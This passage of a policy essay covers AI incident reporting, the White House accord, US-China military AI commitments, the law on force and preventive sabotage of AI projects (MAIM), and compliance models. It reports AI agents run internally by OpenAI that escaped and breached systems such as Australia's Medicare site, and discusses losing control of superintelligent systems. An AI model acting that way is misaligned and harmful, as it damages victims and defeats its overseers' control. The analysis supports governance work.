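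That evidence would still need checking. After OpenAI described what its agent had done, Services Australia's security team searched its own logs for anything else the agent had done. The two governments could make it routine for the developer to describe what happened and for the victim to check that account against its own records.

### The developers' attempts to coordinate

Some developers have asked for limits on themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow AI development. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to rivals without making the world much safer, so the proposal depends on others joining.

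On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk). The one-page text sets out four measures for each company, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use;
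2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor that assesses them;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four measures requires a company to warn a victim or a government, even though the Medicare breach had become public only days earlier. The accord also includes no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

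The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the companies. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether each company has appointed an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge the audit if the company decides what the auditor may see.

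OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November in a post by Brockman and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They wanted evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before its models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggested testing whether people can still reliably monitor what a model is doing. Anews reports that the proposal built on an essay OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

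OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and would also use other tests. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a better model would score lower. Having a single number helps rivals agree on a threshold. But companies can compare their scores only if they use the same text and count words in the same way, and a developer could improve its score by training on that text. Developers can also make a model much better at using tools without making it better at predicting text. An agent could become better at breaking into computers while its perplexity stayed the same, so the other tests would matter a great deal.

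OpenAI wanted common standards because it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. This is a fair description of the problem, though OpenAI also benefits from presenting its caution as a sacrifice. As a first step, the company published its own perplexity scores over time. If rivals did the same, some progress would be possible, but each company would still be reporting its own results. An agreement to stop at a threshold would also raise the competition-law problem most directly.

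### Promises and legal duties

Developers can make voluntary promises faster than governments can pass laws. The six companies signed the accord about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Albanese announced in November that the Australian government would create an AI safety regulator and require developers to report incidents, but it does not plan to introduce the law until 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that failed to notify the government quickly or refused independent checks of their models.

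Without a legal duty to report, a company decides for itself whether to warn anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome such a duty, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Their support makes sense if the duty also covers their rivals, because a developer that reports honestly would no longer look worse than one that stays silent.

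The accord's four measures resemble the United States' rules for company accounts but lack some of their safeguards. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for other services as for the audit. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires an independent committee of a listed company's board to hire the auditor and bars the auditor from selling the company certain other services. A public board sets standards for auditors and inspects their work, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Congress could apply most of this to AI audits, although auditors have had much less time to agree on how to check a model than on how to check accounts.

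A reporting law also depends on its definitions. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. Fifteen days from 12 August would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the act mostly covers deaths, injuries and the risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare breach probably would not have counted. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California, and Australia might not have heard of it.

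Any duty that begins when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to search thoroughly. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, so lawmakers who want early warnings would also need to require such searches. The review that Australia's government commissioned after the breach suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. This would give developers a reason to watch their agents more closely, but fear of prosecution could make them slower to admit what they found.

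Ball proposes a compromise between promises and compulsion. Developers could choose to submit to private bodies authorised by a government, and in return they would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This would give them a reason to join, whereas the accord gives them little. Ball also thinks that rules should apply to companies rather than individual models, so that they cover systems used only internally. Both 2026 break-ins support covering such systems, because OpenAI was running the agents internally when they got out.

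### Can an American accord bind anyone in China?

The accord that six AI companies signed with the Trump White House is not legally binding. All six are American, and American auditors have no right to enter Chinese laboratories. The American government could try to extend the accord's standards to Chinese developers by requiring them to meet the standards before they can buy American chips. But it already restricts those sales, and the new condition would give Chinese developers more reason to look for other suppliers.

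Chinese companies have sometimes joined voluntary agreements that began outside China. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, was among the 16 companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, together with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But it apparently did not release the safety framework that signatories had promised to publish by February 2025. The British and South Korean governments arranged the Seoul commitments, and a Chinese company would find it harder to sign an accord that an American president presents as his own.

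China's laws are much more likely to affect what Chinese developers do. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so an unreleased research agent like the one behind the Medicare breach could fall outside them. Since November 2025, network operators in China have also had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. A Chinese hospital whose computers had failed would clearly have to report it, but a developer whose agent had damaged a hospital in Ohio might not.

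If the United States and China each required their own developers to report as Triolo recommends, with a common deadline, neither country's companies would have to accept the other's law. However, each government would have trouble checking that the other country's companies were reporting everything, or that the other government was passing the reports on.

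## Decisions about the use of force

A late or incomplete report from a developer does the most harm when a government is deciding whether to use force. Frontier AI raises three decisions about the use of force: how much authority people should keep over military action, how to respond when an autonomous agent attacks, and whether to use force against an AI project that looks dangerous. A state could make each decision alone, a directorate could try to agree on it, or the Security Council could take it up.

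### Human authority over military action

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) give the commitment in the same words, which makes it hard for either government to claim it agreed to something else. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, and he had no assurance that the next administration would honour the agreement.

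The Lima commitment covers the decision to launch but not the systems used to detect an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. He doubted the system partly because it was new and partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer who had seen an AI system be right a thousand times might not have doubted it. A leader could then base a launch decision on the system's mistake, even if only humans made that decision.

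The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 apparently extends beyond nuclear weapons, but public accounts of it come mainly from the American side. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his remarks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

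| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Matching written statements from both governments | A television interview | A news report of Xi's remarks |
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, especially major actions | AI in general |
| What people must do | Keep control | Be involved | Keep control |
| Did both presidents agree? | Yes | Yes | It does not say so |
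| Check on compliance | None | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Bessent described the limits on military AI in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version would cover even choosing a supply truck's route. The last covers only the start of an operation, so a general could approve an offensive and leave AI to choose every target after that.

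The limit depends on what counts as "major". Both countries probably agree that an invasion does, but a cyberattack on a power grid or a drone strike on a single ship could also start a war. If "major" excludes such actions, the understanding leaves out many of the cases where AI is most likely to act faster than people can follow. If it includes them, both militaries might have to change how they plan to fight. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean a person approves each shot. Some ships already have automatic defences because a crew could not react in time to an incoming missile.

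A requirement that humans be "involved" in decisions to use force is also vague. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a hostile missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Humans were involved, but they had little time or information to check the system's identification. A useful rule would have to cover how long the person has to decide, what evidence they see and whether they can safely refuse.

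TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even between governments that trusted each other. An inspector can count missiles, but a command centre looks much the same whether its officers weigh an AI system's advice or approve it automatically. Logs would show more, but neither military is likely to hand over records of how it makes nuclear or battlefield decisions. The two governments could at least exchange written rules and hold joint exercises in which officers explain who would approve each decision.

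Each state can decide on its own whether to keep humans in control of its decisions to use force. The United States, Britain and France did so for nuclear weapons in 2022, when they said they would keep human control over the actions that inform and carry out a decision to use them. That wording goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers the information a leader receives. A directorate could make these commitments reciprocal. A general who believes the enemy has removed people from its decisions will want to do the same to keep up, and a promise from the other side may reduce that pressure if the general believes it.

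### The wider talks on military AI

More governments have discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. The third was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration at the time, and that the United States and China did not. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, including Britain, France, Japan, Kenya and Ukraine.

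The A Coruña text is not legally binding, but it is more specific than anything Washington and Beijing have published. It calls for testing before use, records that investigators can check afterwards, clear chains of command and training for the people who operate AI systems, and for governments to consider crisis-communication arrangements. It leaves the question of how much humans should be involved almost as open as Bessent's account does. AI that advises commanders should "support, not replace" their judgement, but the right degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances.

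Some delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign. Others disliked the more concrete commitments, according to Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process. Support fell when the principles became more detailed, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that broad principles will gradually turn into rules. The Singapore international-affairs school RSIS (2026) considers it unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

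The UN General Assembly has drawn far more support, but from a similar group of countries. In December 2025 it adopted three resolutions on military uses of AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). A general resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, and one on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6. The third demanded human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

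| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly on military AI, 2025 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |
| General Assembly on nuclear command systems, 2025 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |
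| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |

The American vote against the resolution on nuclear command systems looks odd a year after Lima. A change of president partly explains it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a similar general resolution in 2024 but objected in 2025 that the new one could lead to a global regime with "centralized control" over AI. But Britain and France also voted against the nuclear resolution, although they had promised human control. They probably accept the principle but do not want other countries to tell them how to run their nuclear forces.

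The general resolution also set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of its kind. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

The Security Council could in theory go further and order all states to keep people in charge of certain weapons, as it ordered them in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But the United States and Russia opposed even the Assembly's non-binding texts, and either could veto a binding Council resolution. A wide group of states can therefore develop the details, but the countries whose armed forces matter most prefer to make vaguer promises to each other or none.

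### Responding to an attack by an agent

A government that suffers an attack by an AI agent has to decide much faster. In the earlier hypothetical case, an American developer's agent disables computers at a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States, but this doesn't show whether Washington ordered it. Attribution, or working out who is responsible, has a technical part and a legal part. Investigators first need to know which program did the damage and who was running it. Lawyers then ask whether international law treats the program's actions as an act of the American state.

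The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual tests for when a state is responsible for others' conduct in 2001. A state is responsible for its own army and officials, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for a private company's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had applied a strict version of the control test to American support for the Contras, a rebel group in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and armed them, but the court held that it would be responsible for their abuses only if it had effective control over the operations in question.

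Under these rules, the United States would not be responsible for the hospital attack merely because the developer was American or had government contracts. It would very likely be responsible if the Pentagon had been running the agent, even if the agent had ignored its instructions. The countries that endorsed the A Coruña text agree that "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)" bear legal responsibility, so a government could not blame the software. But the text does not settle whether the state or a private individual is responsible for a particular attack.

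A state can also break the law by failing to warn others of a danger it knows about. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The ICJ never determined who had laid the mines, but it found in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The same reasoning suggests that a government that knows one of its companies' AI agents is attacking a foreign hospital must warn the hospital. This reasoning is less useful when only the company knows about the attack, and a government could more easily deny knowledge if it never asked its developers about such incidents. Legally requiring companies to report them would therefore also make their government easier to hold to account.

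American responsibility alone would not justify China's use of force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council immediately. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

The ICJ reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. To judge whether a cyberattack qualifies, many governments compare its damage with what bombs or missiles would cause. Reading files on Australia's Medicare website falls far short of that level. An attack that cut the power to several hospitals and killed patients might qualify.

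It is less clear whether an accident can be an armed attack. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ considered whether Iran had aimed at American ships in particular, and some lawyers infer from this that an armed attack requires intent. A government whose hospitals are failing may reply that it cannot wait to learn what anyone intended. That is a fair point while the damage continues, but a much weaker one once the agent has stopped.

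The United States and some other countries claim a right to use force against armed groups abroad when the host government is "unable or unwilling" to stop them. Brazil and Mexico are among the governments that have challenged this doctrine, since it lets a victim state bomb a country that did not attack it. The doctrine is harder to apply to an attack by an AI agent, because the host government or the developer may be able to shut the agent down. If a call to Washington would stop the agent, force is not necessary. A working incident channel would therefore affect whether using force is lawful, as well as whether it is wise, because the victim state would have to explain why it had not called first.

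China could still block traffic from American servers, expel diplomats or, if the United States had broken a legal duty, respond in proportion by suspending some of its own obligations to Washington. Hacking into the American servers to stop the agent would be legally more doubtful, because it might violate American sovereignty. A government in an emergency may do it anyway and argue that it had no other way to prevent grave harm.

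The victim will almost always make the first decision alone, because neither the Security Council nor a directorate can investigate within an hour. The Council could examine the incident later, but the United States could veto measures against itself. A directorate would be most useful before an incident. For instance, Washington and Beijing could agree that the victim will not use force for 48 hours if the other government promptly confirms the incident, stops the agent and helps repair the damage.

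An attacker could exploit such a pause by calling a deliberate attack an accident. The two governments could reduce this risk by ending the pause if the damage resumed or the evidence contradicted the first account. They would have to weigh the remaining risk against the danger of a war over a software fault. A third country would gain little from the arrangement unless it could join. If the hospital were in Kenya, for example, Kenya would keep its right of self-defence but could hardly use force against the United States.

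### Deterrence by sabotage

So far the harm has already happened. A harder case is an AI project that has not attacked anyone but might give its owner overwhelming power, or escape its owner's control. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would use sabotage to stop such a project. Their reasoning runs as follows:

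1. A state with AI far beyond anyone else's might be able to disarm its rivals, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. It might instead lose control of the system, which would endanger its rivals as well as itself.
3. Rivals could not accept either outcome, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.
4. They would have ways to do it, from spying and hacking a training run to attacking power supplies or bombing data centres.
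5. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from trying to win outright, so it may hold back.

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens a devastating response after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to damage an AI project before its owner can use it. They regarded MAIM partly as a description of the position AI powers were already in. To make it safer, they wanted rivals to understand in advance which actions could lead to which responses, and wanted data centres built away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

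Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that feels threatened by a rival's AI project decides for itself whether to sabotage it, without any group's agreement. MAIM is therefore neither a concert nor a collective security system. It could still work better with a directorate, since rivals could use regular talks to explain what they would not tolerate.

Critics have concentrated on whether a rival could tell when to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat a project in which AI systems do AI research without people, each generation building the next, as the main danger sign. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrasted this with a nuclear launch, which both sides would recognise, because AI research passes from people to machines gradually. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that this trigger also comes too late, because progress could become very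 fast soon afterwards. He preferred earlier limits that outsiders could observe more easily.

In an article later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics by arguing that deterrence does not need perfectly clear lines and that states can make them clearer over time. The Cold War gives this argument some support, since neither side knew exactly what the other would fight for over Berlin. But both sides could at least see where the troops were. If Chinese analysts have to guess how much of an American laboratory's research is automated, the uncertainty could lead a government to strike too early instead of making it cautious.

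Hidden or dispersed facilities make the guess harder. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, warned that a breakthrough in methods could let a developer advance with much less computation than its rivals expect. The rivals might miss a dangerous project because they were looking for a huge data centre, or attack a harmless one because it was large. A developer could also divide its work among several sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere.

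Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies can learn what satellites miss. A frontier project employs many people who talk to one another and use computers that a rival can hack. Moving the work into bunkers would be expensive and slow, and dividing it among more sites would give an intruder more places to enter. This argument is convincing for today's large projects, but less so if powerful models become cheap to train. It also assumes that each government will tolerate constant spying inside its leading companies.

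Escalation is the most serious problem. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND argued that the threat could encourage pre-emptive attacks, and that a strike on another great power's territory could start a major war. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. The United States would hardly treat a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas as a limited measure to slow down research, and China would not accept a similar American strike either.

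Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that missiles are the last resort and that covert hacking could accomplish much of the sabotage. They also argue that the danger comes from the race itself. If one country openly tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has named the idea. On this view, discussing the threat publicly gives governments a chance to manage it.

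Stuxnet, the best-known act of cyber sabotage, offers only partial support. The attack, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010 without starting a war. But it only delayed Iran, which replaced the machines and later expanded the plant. A delay of some months might be valuable in AI if governments used it to negotiate. Otherwise, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly at a target that was now watching for it.

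### Osirak and the law on preventive strikes

The UN Charter leaves very little room for states to pursue this strategy by force. Article 2(4) prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another, and the ICJ has explained that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Threatening to bomb data centres as a deterrent would therefore be legally doubtful even if no attack followed. Covert hacking that causes no physical damage is less clearly a use of force, but it may still violate the target country's sovereignty.

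Some governments claim a right to strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test, from an 1837 clash between Britain and the United States, requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A rival's training of a model would rarely meet this test, because the feared attack might never come. A supporter of MAIM could argue that the test is out of date, since a country might have no chance to defend itself once a superintelligent system existed. But if the test were relaxed, almost any state could call a rival's research a future attack.

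The Security Council considered a similar argument in 1981. On 7 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and that bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel did neither.

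On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The resolution strongly condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called on Israel not to repeat such acts or threats, and recognised that Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions, because the United States would not have accepted them. The United States briefly held back some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered. Although the Council had rejected its legal argument, Israel faced few consequences, and in 2007 it attacked a suspected Syrian reactor.

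Historians disagree about whether the strike worked. Iraq did not have a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and many American officials were glad of that during the Gulf War. But Iraq responded to the bombing with a much larger secret programme. The political scientist Dan Reiter cites estimates that its staff rose from about 400 to 7,000. Inspectors uncovered most of the programme only after Iraq lost the war. A country whose data centre had been bombed could likewise move its work to hidden sites, and copies of its models would make it easier to start again.

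The Osirak strike is a weaker precedent for AI in one respect, because Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas no treaty forbids countries from training powerful models. A government that attacked an AI project could not claim that its target had broken a promise, so it would have to persuade others that the research was too dangerous to permit. That would be hard if it was doing similar research itself.

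### Who could authorise force

If the United States and China agreed that a developer in Brazil was about to train a system that nobody could control, they could act as a directorate by sharing intelligence, stopping chip sales to the developer and putting pressure on the Brazilian government. Their agreement would not make an attack lawful. An attack would need Security Council authorisation unless Brazil consented or an armed attack had given a state the right of self-defence.

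The two governments would need seven more votes on the Security Council and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Seeking a resolution would be slow, but it would force them to show their evidence to countries that did not share their interests. The two governments might instead act without a resolution, as several powerful states have done. Brazil would then have the law on its side but little other protection, much as Iraq did when Israel bombed its nuclear reactor in 1981.

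Neither arrangement is effective against a great power's own project. A directorate of two cannot outvote one of its members, and China and the United States can each veto Council measures against themselves. The veto also protects a permanent member that attacks another state. The Council condemned Israel for bombing Osirak but did not condemn the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, in which the United States took part.

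Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped the threat of sabotage would restrain the states that no institution can restrain, but their argument gives each of these states the right to decide when the other has gone too far. International law offers no such right, and the UN Security Council could not create one over the target's veto. Because of the same veto power, the Council could authorise force against a data centre in Brazil but not against the much larger ones in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

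## When agreements hold without an enforcer

None of the arrangements in the earlier sections had an authority that could force its strongest members to comply. Some lasted for decades anyway, while others failed at their first serious test.

| Arrangement | Members | How they decide | Source of information | Penalty for a breach | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Five great powers | Consensus, without a veto | Diplomats, and armies that anyone could see | Isolation, or joint action by the others | Restrained its members until about 1854 |
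| League of Nations | Most states, but not the United States | Usually unanimity | Members and commissions of inquiry | Loss of trade and finance | Failed over Abyssinia in 1936 |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto | Governments and UN officials | Sanctions or force | Still works, but not against a permanent member |
| Iran nuclear agreement | Iran, six powers and the EU | Five votes out of eight, with snapback for sanctions | International inspectors | Return of UN sanctions | Broke down after the United States left in 2018 |
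| Hotline and Incidents at Sea agreement | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | No joint decisions | Messages that each side can partly check with its own ships and radar | The other side may stop too | Both outlasted the Cold War |
| US-China military channels | United States and China | Either side can suspend them | Each side's own ships and aircraft | The other side may stop too | China cut several in 2022; talks later resumed |
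| Lima statement on nuclear decisions | United States and China | Both must agree | Almost none | None | No known breach, and no way to check |
| US-China AI incident channel | United States and China | Both must agree | Developers, through their governments | None published | Agreed in September 2026, details not public |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Each company signs for itself | External auditors | None | First deadline at the end of 2026 |

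The arrangements with the heaviest formal penalties did not last longest. The hotline, which has no penalty, has outlasted both the League, which could cut a country off from trade, and snapback, which could restore six UN resolutions at once. This doesn't show that penalties are useless, because governments tend to write them into the agreements they most expect others to break.

In the arrangements that lasted, members could usually see whether the others were complying, and the state harmed by a breach could retaliate. If Soviet captains harassed another navy's ships, that navy could harass Soviet ships in return. The League's members could see that Italy had invaded Abyssinia, but they had to punish Italy on someone else's behalf and at their own expense. A small group has an advantage over collective security here because its members mostly retaliate for harm to themselves.

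### How quickly a breach must come to light

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai explains that a simple model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has shaped much of the work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In any single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Cooperation can survive if the two sides meet again and each can respond to what the other did. In this model, institutions help mainly by telling members who has complied.

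Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of AI models. Each month, a government receives one of these payoffs:

- T if it cheats while the other complies;
- R if both comply;
- P if neither complies any longer.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a gain next month counts compared with the same gain now. A cheater gets T each month for k months, until the other side finds out. Both sides then abandon the agreement for good and get P each month.

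A government that always complies gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A government that cheats gets T for the first k months and P afterwards, which adds up to [T(1−δ^k) + δ^k P]/(1−δ). Complying pays at least as well if

R ≥ T(1−δ^k) + δ^k P,

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, the agreement holds if each side can detect cheating within six months. If the payoff from cheating rises to T = 9, the right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and the agreement holds only if each side can detect cheating within two months. By comparison, Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days, although nobody had tried to hide it from the developer.

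These results depend heavily on δ. A government that discounted the future only at an interest rate of 5 percent a year could tolerate a delay of about 14 years in the first example. A government with a monthly δ of 0.9 values a gain a year away at only 28 percent of the same gain today. This lower δ may suit AI better, because δ also reflects the chance that the agreement will soon end or stop mattering. After 2018, few governments will assume that an American promise will outlast the president who made it, and a leader who expects someone to win the AI race within two years has little reason to care about later gains.

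The model also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. But one side might mistake a runaway agent for evidence of a secret project, and if each side responds to any suspicion by abandoning the agreement for good, a single misunderstanding would end it. A milder response would let the agreement survive mistakes but would deter cheating less. An incident channel could therefore support a limit on training by giving each side a chance to explain a suspicious event before the other reacts.

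### Why a permanent lead changes the result

The threat in this model is that both sides eventually return to P. A cheater that has already gained a lasting lead would get something better, which we can call L. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−L).

With T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, a cheater that keeps L = 2.5 is deterred only if it expects to be detected within two months instead of six. If L is above 3, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and no detection is fast enough, because the cheater would be better off than under the agreement even after being detected. Any agreement to stay out of a race has this problem if one side believes it can win outright.

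Whether a few months of secret work could produce such a lead depends partly on how fast AI improves. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months. At those rates, a developer that worked in secret while its rival stood still would have models able to handle tasks roughly one and a half times as long after two months, and about three to four times as long after six.

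These calculations probably exaggerate what a cheater could gain, since a secret project would have to hide its chips and staff and might progress more slowly than the open industry. The ability to complete longer tasks is also not a direct measure of military power. Leads have been short so far. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) noted that some freely available models nearly matched the best closed ones in certain abilities after about three months, although it put the usual lag at more than six. A rival that can catch up within a year can still punish a cheater. This would change if AI systems began to do most AI research themselves, because a small lead could then grow before anyone had time to respond.

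### Do governments keep only easy promises?

Governments seem to keep most of their international agreements, which looks encouraging for an agreement on AI. Scholars in the 1990s disagreed about what this record means. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) proposed that anyone trying to improve compliance should start by assuming that states generally intend to keep their word. They did not claim to have proved this, and asked, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

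Chayes and Chayes gave several reasons for assuming that states generally comply with treaties. Governments do not have time to keep reassessing every treaty, so they follow the established rule. No state has to sign a treaty that harms it, and long negotiations bring the text closer to what each side wants. A treaty also creates routines inside ministries, where an official who wants to break the rule has to persuade colleagues who are used to following it. Chayes and Chayes thought states usually fell short because of unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or changes nobody could control. They recommended clearer procedures, technical help and more openness, and had little faith in sanctions.

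Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their agreements but thought they did so by choosing easy ones. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. Its performance wouldn't show that rehearsals are unnecessary, because it may have switched to easier music.

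"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In the paper's model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

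Some Cold War arms control agreements required little of the countries that signed them. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any more. The second, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War required more, and they broke it more often. Japan's cruiser Atago was 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers also exceeded the limit.

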